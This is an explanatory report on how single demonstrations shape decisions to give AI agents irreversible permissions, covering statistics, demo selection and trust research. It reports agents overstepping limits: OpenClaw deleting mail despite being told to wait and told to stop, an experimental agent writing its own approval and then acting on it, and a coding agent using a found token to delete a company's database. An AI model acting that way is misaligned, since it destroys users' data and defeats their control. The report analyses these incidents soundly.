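# How Single Demonstrations Influence Decisions to Give AI Agents Irreversible Permissions

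## Agents, permissions and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions on someone's behalf, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, has to decide what it may do, and may have seen it succeed only once or a few times. A wrong decision often does little harm because somebody can correct the result. But deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment may be impossible to undo. The deployer needs to know how often the agent fails at such actions and how bad the worst failure is, and a success gives little information about either.

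### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, so she knew more than most users about how such systems go wrong. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it orders by chat from her phone. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that clearing inboxes was the first thing OpenClaw's website advertised. Yue had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. Then she pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

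The agent deleted mail anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced Yue's 23 February posts on his blog, describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent runs one command after another, including one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what the agent was doing and then telling it three times to stop. The deletions ended only when she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. According to readers cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw has a built-in halt for a plain "stop" message, but none of her three orders consisted of that word alone.

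When another user asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's safeguards or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks." She attributed the technical failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a long session nears that limit, the software replaces the history with a much shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the instruction to wait was lost. She was not sure that this explained everything, because she had tried to remove every "be proactive" line from the agent's instruction files before the incident and thought she might have missed one.

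Her diagnosis is plausible, because researchers have since reproduced the failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a mailbox of 460 messages and a version of Yue's instruction, and compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They took 20 runs to that point and continued each one five times, with prompts such as "keep going" that never authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continued sessions, made up of 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction and 2 of the 25 where it had kept it. The direction of the difference is clear enough, but the rates are rough because the sessions shared only 20 distinct summaries.

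*The Missing Boundary* (2026) distinguishes the effect of shortening an agent's history from the effect of losing the user's limits. Across five models and four kinds of task, agents stayed under control when they had either the full history or a summary that kept the limits. Control failed only when the summary left them out. Restoring a lost instruction may not fully solve the problem, however. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it wrote its own approval-like statement and then acted on it. The deletions may have continued because the agent still had the summary, which could already have recast the job as deleting mail.

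Much about the original incident remains undocumented. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports hundreds of lost messages, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports thousands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete messages, and relies on a single news report of Yue's own account. None of these accounts gives the size of the toy inbox, how many times she used the agent on it, the model behind OpenClaw or the text of the faulty summary. They also don't establish whether she got her mail back.

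### What she had permitted

The incident database lists Yue as the deployer and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as a developer. An attempt is one complete run of the agent on one task, and it ends in success or failure. Yue's weeks with the toy inbox amount to a demonstration, meaning one or a few successes seen by someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

The failure rate is the probability that a single attempt fails in a stated way. The type of failure must be stated because suggesting the deletion of the wrong newsletter is a different failure from deleting without asking, and the two can have very different rates. The rate also depends on the conditions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, unapproved deletion rose from zero observed cases to 30% of sessions when the mailbox became too large for the context window, although the agent and the request were the same. Someone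 who watched only one of the other 70 sessions would have seen the agent follow its instructions.

A permission is whatever the agent's tools and credentials allow it to do. Yue had told OpenClaw to wait, so she probably didn't think she had granted it permission to delete mail. By this definition she had, because OpenClaw could delete mail throughout the session and her order existed only as a sentence in the chat. In Wang and colleagues' test, too, the delete command ran whenever the agent called it, with no separate approval step. An instruction in the chat works only while the agent has it and follows it. A control outside the model, such as a mail account that blocks deletions, would have worked with or without the instruction.

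A deployer can revoke a permission at any time, and Yue in effect did so when she killed the processes. Revoking it prevents further deletions but does not restore messages already deleted. Whether those can be recovered depends on how they were deleted, because Gmail has one command that deletes messages permanently and another that moves them to the trash. Google's *Method* page for the permanent-delete command warns that it cannot be undone and recommends the trash command instead. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says that trashed messages stay recoverable for 30 days, and that in accounts managed by an organisation, administrators then have another 25 days to restore them. The agent's note in Yue's screenshot used the word "trash", so if the command did what the note described, she may have lost nothing permanently. Her case is therefore weak evidence of irreversible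 loss, though it is good evidence that an agent deleted messages without approval.

### The same command with and without a backup

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with an acceptable amount of time and money. The definition needs this limit because someone with unlimited time and money could undo almost anything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses nearly the same test, counting an action as irreversible when no compensating step exists or when the cost of that step is prohibitive.

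A command's name is a poor guide to whether it is safe. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the party that acted can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. All three conditions depend on the action's surroundings. In the paper's tests, unsaved text in a plain form could be recovered after the browser tab was closed in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Restoring a file from a saved copy worked perfectly when nobody had changed the file since. When somebody had, restoring the whole file erased that person's later work every time.

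A case from April 2026 shows how much the systems around an agent can matter to a business. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Crane, described the episode in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while it was still going on. A coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, the rehearsal copy of its system, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token, a stored key that authorises whoever presents it, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held both the live database and its backups, so one command deleted both in nine seconds. The newest separate backup was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane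 spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported. The deletion had looked final to the deployer for days, and only the provider could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi's second condition therefore rules out calling it restorable, and they would class it as hard to recover because the deployer needed outside help.

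Railway's own post-mortem (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) explains that a volume deleted through the company's web dashboard was already recoverable for 48 hours, while the same request through the programming interface took effect at once and could not be undone. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Customers could then undo the kind of deletion that Crane had spent his weekend dealing with, without any change to their agents.

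Recovering the data is also only part of undoing an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that whether an action has been reversed should be judged by its consequences rather than by the commands involved. For example, restoring a local file does not retract a release that the public has already downloaded. Railway returned the database, but the rental firms had already spent Saturday without it.

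Destructive access is permission to take irreversible actions that can destroy something of value. The Railway case shows that a deployer cannot recognise destructive access from a list of permissions alone. Permission to delete a volume is destructive access if the only backups are stored in that volume, but it is close to ordinary housekeeping if a tested copy is stored elsewhere. The deployer can therefore reduce the stakes by changing the agent's environment, such as where backups are kept, without learning anything new about the agent. Where that is impossible, the decision depends on tail risk, the danger from rare failures with very large losses, which cannot be seen in an average success rate.

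### Three kinds of demonstration

People use the word "demonstration" for evidence of very different quality. The simplest case is a single fair success, in which an agent completes a real task in one attempt, under the conditions of actual use, and the viewer would have seen the attempt even if it had failed. This is honest evidence, but it is only one observation, and an agent that fails one time in ten will still produce it nine times in ten.

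A chosen success is one that somebody picked from many attempts. Suppose a company records an agent attempting a task forty times and publishes the best recording. The recording is genuine and shows that the agent can do the task, but viewers can't tell from it whether the agent nearly always succeeds or succeeded only once. To tell the difference, they would need to know how many attempts there were and how the others ended.

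Yue's toy inbox was a run of easy successes, meaning repeated successes under milder conditions than the agent would later meet. This is perhaps the most persuasive of the three, since the deployer did the testing personally, did it more than once and hid nothing. But more repetition doesn't help. By Yue's account, the failure began with compaction, which her toy inbox was too small to trigger, so another month of sorting it would have made her more confident without testing the part that failed. The 20 runs in the experiment by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern, with no deletions before compaction.

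### What the two cases leave open

Yue's story is weak evidence that demonstrations lead people to hand over destructive access, because the only support for that link is one sentence she wrote afterwards about her own state of mind. She did take a precaution, and someone who had never run a test might have relied on the same instruction and lost the same mail. An approval step outside the chat would have protected her however confident she was.

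PocketOS fits the reading even less well. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that he watched the agent succeed and then decided to trust it with his database. He had created the token to manage web domains, and wrote that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete volumes. Since nobody knew there was a decision to make about that permission, nobody weighed any evidence about the agent's reliability.

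The first question is how much these three kinds of demonstration lead deployers to grant destructive access, compared with causes such as badly scoped credentials, missing approval steps and convenience. The second is what evidence and safeguards deployers should require before granting it, given that a demonstration is often the only evidence they have.

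## What one success says about the failure rate

A single demonstration is least misleading when it is a fair success, meaning that the deployer watches one real attempt and would have seen any failure. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how high the failure rate could still be after such a success.

### A fair success

Call the failure rate q, so that each attempt succeeds with probability 1 - q. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, an agent gets through n attempts without a failure with probability (1 - q)^n. Unreliable agents seldom manage a long clean run, and statisticians use that fact to set a limit. They find the failure rate at which a clean run of n attempts would happen only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as incompatible with the result. Setting (1 - q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives:

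q = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. After one success in one trial, the bound is 95%. An agent that fails 19 times in 20 would still succeed in a single trial one time in 20, so by this standard the deployer cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so it doesn't imply that the agent probably fails 95% of the time. The confidence level describes the method. A deployer who always calculates bounds this way will set them below the true failure rate at most one time in 20.

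For large n, the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(-3/n), which is close to 1 - 3/n when n is large. After 100 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

| Attempts, all successful | Upper confidence bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Chance that the next 100 all succeed |
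|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use | 67% | 2% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 86% | 6% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 95% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 99% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 99.7% | 75% |

The last two columns come from a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how likely each success rate seemed beforehand) and updates it on the evidence. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every success rate p (equal to 1 - q) from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Because the probability of a success is p, one success changes the probability density from 1 to 2p. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the average of p under that new density, the integral of p × 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the general formula, the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century. It gives the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

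The chance that the next m attempts all succeed is the integral of p^m × 2p, which is 2/(m + 2). This is 67% for one attempt, but for 100 attempts it is 2/102, or just under 2%. The chance falls this far because an agent needs a success rate of about 99.3% to have even odds of 100 successes in a row, and one success is weak evidence that an agent is that good. Under the uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds 99% was 1% before the demonstration and is 2% after it.

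Someone who gives an agent standing access to a mailbox relies on it in every later session, so the last column of the table is more useful to her than the one before it.

One could reasonably object that few deployers know as little as the uniform prior assumes, because they have read reviews or used earlier versions. If a deployer's prior has an average success rate of 90% (for example, a density of 9p^8, where p is the success rate), one success raises that average to 91%. It also raises the chance that the next 100 attempts all succeed from 8.3% to 9.1%. This deployer is more optimistic than one with a uniform prior, but nearly all of that optimism was there before the demonstration. The demonstration can't show whether it is justified, which depends on the reviews and the earlier versions.

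A single success is weak evidence of a low failure rate. An agent that fails one time in 1,000 has a 0.999 probability of succeeding in a fair demonstration, and an agent that fails one time in ten has a 0.9 probability. Whatever the prior, one success therefore favours the more reliable agent by only 1.11 to 1. For most irreversible actions, the decision depends on telling these two agents apart.

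### A chosen success

Now suppose that somebody else ran the agent n times and shows the deployer one success. All n attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^n, so the chance of having at least one success to show is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

Suppose a developer runs an agent 20 times in private and publishes one success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to produce a success to publish. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time fails all 20 times with probability 0.9^20, about 12%, so it produces at least one success 88% of the time. The published success therefore favours the better agent by only about 1.14 to 1, whereas success on a single attempt whose result would have been published either way would favour it by 9 to 1. A viewer who began by thinking the two agents equally likely should be 53% sure of the better agent in the first case and 90% sure in the second.

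If the publisher keeps recording until an attempt succeeds, even this small advantage disappears, because any agent with some chance of success will eventually produce a successful recording. Readers then can't tell a good agent from a poor one just because such a recording exists.

If the publisher disclosed how many of the 20 attempts had succeeded, the evidence would overwhelmingly favor the good agent if the number were 18 and the poor agent if it were one. Without those results, even a rational viewer who knew that there had been 20 attempts could not get stronger evidence than 1.14 to 1. Ignoring the missing attempts is an error that psychologists call selection neglect.

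The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but real results depart from this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports scores on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts (pass@4). If each attempt at each task had had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It probably fell short because it could hardly ever solve some of the tasks, so trying again seldom helped. Choosing the best of several attempts at one fixed task can therefore exaggerate an agent's ability less than the formula predicts. But a publisher usually chooses the task as well, and can leave out the ones on which the agent always fails.

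### Tesla, Gemini and Devin

The formula also assumes the recording shows a real success at the task the viewer has in mind. Several well-known demonstrations did not meet that condition.

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through city streets. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023) quotes the opening caption, which read "The car is driving itself" and said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash that the car was not driving itself with technology Tesla had deployed, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). The team had already mapped a fixed route in three dimensions, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto.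 Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself.

In testimony quoted in Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023), Elluswamy defended the video by saying that Tesla had meant it to show what the company could build, not to "accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016". That aim is coherent, but the caption was in the present tense, and a viewer deciding whether to take their hands off the wheel needed to know what the car could do at the time. For that viewer, the crash into the fence would have been the most useful part of the filming, because it showed what a failure looked like. Selecting only the best run discards evidence of how severe failures are as well as how often they happen.

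Google's video of its Gemini model, published in December 2023, misrepresented the task more than the result. Gemini probably did succeed at what Google gave it, but viewers thought they were watching it do something harder. The video appeared to show Gemini watching a person's hands live and commenting aloud. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported the next day that Google had made it from still frames and typed prompts. In one scene, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a person's gestures. Google's developer post, published alongside the video, shows that the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game. Google pointed out that the video's description had disclosed that responses were sped up and shortened. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video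 illustrated what products built on the model could look like.

Cognition, a start-up, introduced its coding agent Devin in March 2024, and one of its videos showed the agent doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Carl Brown, a software developer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, later compared the video with the job posting. The customer had asked for instructions for running a computer-vision model on a cloud server, but Devin ran the model without producing the instructions. Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

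Cognition's best defence is that it published much better evidence at the same time as the video. Its launch material reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of 570 real software issues without help, a strong result in early 2024. Readers could tell from that figure that the agent usually failed. They could also work out how little the video added, since an agent with that success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

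Companies now often disclose more about their clips. In a footnote on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that the demonstration clips are edited excerpts and that the times beside them show how long the full runs took. This addresses the complaint about speed in the Gemini video, but the footnote doesn't give the number of attempts.

Selection can also happen before anyone records anything. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but objected that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. If he is right, the first reports came disproportionately from people inclined to share successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described the benchmark graphs for a later version as "somewhat selected", but noted that readers could click through to the rest. Readers who can see all the results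 can correct for the selection.

### A success in easier conditions

A deployer who does all the testing personally avoids these problems, but may still test on tasks that lack the feature that causes failure. Suppose that a share h of the real tasks has some difficult feature, such as a mailbox too large for the agent's context window, and that none of the test tasks has it. The failure rate in actual use is then a weighted average:

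(1 - h) × (failure rate on easy tasks) + h × (failure rate on difficult tasks)

Testing on easy tasks reduces uncertainty only about the failure rate on easy tasks. The failure rate on difficult tasks could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If h is the share of real tasks that are difficult, the upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate after n successes on easy tasks is (1 - h) × (1 - 0.05^(1/n)) + h, which falls towards h as n grows. If one real task in ten is difficult, 300 successes give a bound of 10.9%, and a million give a bound of 10%. If all the real tasks have the difficult feature, as with a mailbox that always exceeds the context window, h is 1 and the bound stays at 100%.

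In the compaction experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent had no failures in 20 runs before compaction, which gives an upper confidence bound of 14% on its failure rate. But the agent deleted mail without approval in 30% of the sessions that continued past compaction. The bound was valid only for sessions that had not yet reached that point.

Easy successes are some evidence, since an agent that is good at small mailboxes is often better than average at large ones. But this inference holds only if both tasks test the same ability, and more easy trials can't show whether they do. Compaction is one way the tasks can differ, because the software then discards text however well the model was following it before. A deployer who suspects that size matters can test large mailboxes directly, but it is safer to draw test tasks at random from the real work, so that difficult features turn up about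 as often as they will in use.

### One model, two scores

Test conditions also affect results in careful, unstaged measurements of the newest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard setup.

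The two setups differ in the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous version, which scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

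OpenAI had defended the adapted setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each step. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that the adapted test is a better guide to actual use because the company trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

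François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

OpenAI's argument is sound, so the lower score is not necessarily the more accurate one. The adapted result is a better guide for someone who uses the model in Codex, and the standard result is a better guide for someone who connects it to other software that discards its reasoning. An open-source agent program might resemble either setup or neither, so the deployer would have to check.

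Chollet's condition about clear reporting is harder to meet once a number starts to circulate. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. OpenAI's launch page gave the 99.9% score in an opening paragraph and mentioned the harness in a footnote. Its results table compared that score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. The table exaggerated the improvement, which was still very large when both models used the standard harness.

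ARC Prize's *Results* table lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2, with a score of 81.2% by Faisal's account. A reader choosing between the two models could pick a different one depending on which scores they saw.

The 99.9% was also selected, though to a lesser degree. OpenAI publishes the highest score from any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. ARC Prize tested six settings. With the adapted harness, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so reporting the best one made little difference. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a deployer who chose a lower effort setting could have seen far worse performance than the best score suggested.

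Even a perfect score in the right harness would come from games that differ from a job with destructive access. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The player also has nothing of value to lose. Compaction helped OpenAI's models in the games, where a summary has to preserve the rules and the plan, but in Yue's inbox, by her account, it removed an instruction not to act. A high score with compaction turned on is therefore good evidence that a model can keep pursuing a goal through a long session, but not that it will keep to a user's limits.

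### When one success is enough

One real success is enough to refute the claim that no AI system can do a certain task, because it shows that the success rate is above zero. This holds no matter how many attempts came before it or who chose the recording.

A success can also rule out weak systems when the task is hard enough. Suppose a weak system would solve a problem one time in 1,000 and a strong one would solve it half the time. A success on a single attempt favours the strong system by 500 to 1. Even if the publisher chose the success from 20 hidden attempts, it favours the strong system by about 50 to 1, because the weak system has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Selection weakens the evidence most when a mediocre agent can occasionally do the task, which is true of much office work.

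In some kinds of work, only the best attempt matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the previous bound was 240. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a correct one stays correct even if the model produced 99 failed arguments first. Those failures would have used only computing time. When a person can check each result before using it and easily discard the bad ones, a deployer has good reason to care about an agent's best performance. Irreversible actions have no such check unless someone adds one, so failed attempts take effect too.

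Success on a very hard task also doesn't reliably predict performance on tasks that people find easier. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that people can learn by playing. OpenAI traced much of that low score to the harness, the software around the model, which discarded its reasoning. This makes the example more useful to deployers, because it shows that a model capable of original mathematics can do badly because of the software it runs in.

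A single failure is more informative than a single success when the tolerable failure rate is low. By the 95% standard, one fair success rules out only failure rates above 95%. One fair failure rules out rates below 5%, and 5% is far too high for an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its data. A deployer who sees one fair attempt end in an unapproved deletion therefore has enough evidence to refuse the permission, but would need more than one successful attempt to grant it.

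But this applies only to failures the deployer would have seen either way, and the failures that become news are as heavily selected as the successes in a launch video. An agent that destroys something once in 100,000 sessions is almost certain to do so at least once in a million sessions, and people will hear about that session and not the others. Yue's lost mail and the deleted PocketOS database show what can happen when an agent holds such permissions, but we can't tell from either story how often the agent involved fails.

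## How people turn early successes into trust

Probability theory determines how much one success should change a deployer's opinion of an agent, but people often change their opinions too much or too little. In most experiments on this, people accept or reject a computer's answer, which is a smaller step than giving an agent standing permission to delete files. But the experiments can still be used to distinguish several mistakes people can make when they watch a demonstration.

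### Trust that matches reliability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is the act of depending on the agent. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

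Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is in the conditions of use. People who trust a system too much tend to hand it work that it does badly, while people who trust it too little tend to refuse help that would have improved the result. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

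Trust can be about right for a system as a whole and still be wrong for one of its functions. Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is, meaning whether it distinguishes between the system's functions and modes. Yue's trust in OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive may have been reasonable, but her trust in it to keep obeying an order to wait during a long session was too high.

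*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people supervising automated systems. It finds that operators monitor a system poorly when other work competes for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this. Even after training, people also act on wrong recommendations and miss problems the system hasn't flagged. Both failings affect experts as well as novices, so Yue's mistake isn't surprising despite her background in alignment. These studies cover the supervision of systems already in use, but other experiments are closer to the judgement a deployer makes beforehand.

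### Success at something people find hard

Success on a very hard task is strong evidence of an agent's ability only if weak agents would almost never succeed at it, and a viewer rarely knows how often they would. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people estimate this from what they know about humans.

Their model starts from a sensible way of judging people. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. A success on a hard problem favours the strong student by 6 to 1, and a success on an easy one by only about 1.2 to 1. Failures work the other way round. A failure on an easy problem favours the weak student by 4 to 1, and a failure on a hard one by 2.25 to 1. Someone who applies this reasoning to an AI needs to know which problems are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people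 use the difficulty for humans instead, at least in part, and they call this human projection. The perceived difficulty of a task is then:

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 - λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

To test the idea, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict the AI's results. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults they recruited, and it failed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard.

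They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on ten problems each. On average, participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. In 43% of their predictions, they gave it a 100% chance of success. They hadn't yet seen any of its results on the test, but the instructions had included three short clips of it answering other prompts. Without a group that saw no clips, we can't tell whether the clips contributed to this confidence.

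Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its actual result on a different problem, and estimated again. A success raised their estimates more when the solved problem was one that people find hard. According to the fitted slope, success on a problem that 87% of people get wrong added about 13 percentage points more than success on one that 7% get wrong. The effect was weaker for failures, with a failure on an easy problem lowering estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. How hard people find a problem had no bearing on how well ChatGPT did, so it should not have affected the estimates.

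Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that part of this effect may come from how similar the problems seemed. Participants always estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, so they may have given more weight to a success on another hard problem. The experiment also covered only school mathematics, so it is weak evidence that someone impressed by an AI's proof would trust the AI with a mailbox.

A second experiment suggests that projection can persist even after much experience. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices between an AI and a human. The human succeeded more often on half the tasks (78% against 66%), and the AI succeeded more often on the other half (66% against 23%). Participants learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. At the end they chose who should do a final batch of each type, and the best choice was to give the first type to the human and the second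 to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both batches and 55% split the work correctly. When the instructions described it as a black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, many deployers direct their agents through a chat window, as Yue did, which is closer to the chatbot presentation.

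In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. These judgements were regular enough for software to predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give each model.

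A cautious person uses a model only where they feel most sure of it, so the model's average accuracy matters less than how often it fails on those questions. A more capable model can fail on them often if its good answers make people sure of it on questions it still gets wrong. GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models will fail in different places, but deployers face the same problem. Restricting an agent to the jobs that seem safest helps only if the deployer can tell which jobs are actually safest.

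### Successes that somebody else chose

A viewer who takes a chosen success for a fair sample will be far too impressed by it.

In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) studied how people respond to advertised fund performance. Fund companies advertise their best-performing funds, and the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection clear. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection well enough but don't think about the funds they aren't shown.

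Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested that explanation in a stricter setting at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three, and it hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

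In one round the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110, so the four visible numbers averaged 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100 and had an expected value of 70 each, so the correct estimate for the average of all six was 110. In a control group of 38 people, who saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers, the average estimate was 109.8. Among the 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers, it was 119.4.

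Across all the rounds, estimates fell roughly halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers, but this combines people who corrected fully with people who didn't correct at all. Practising on six tasks with feedback made no difference, but a reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut the error by about half. Enke also found that people neglected the hidden numbers more often when the rest of the arithmetic was harder, even when inferring a hidden number took no more work. It seems many participants could have made the correction but never thought of it.

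Viewers of an agent's launch video usually know less about how the footage was chosen than Enke's participants, who learned the selection rule beforehand. A reminder like the one in Enke's study could still prompt a deployer to ask the publisher how the agent's other attempts went.

Other users' results can mislead in the same way. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes, and the bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated. Experienced users of an agent may create a similar problem because they have learned which jobs not to give it, so a newcomer who sees only their results will expect too much of it.

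### Early errors and early successes

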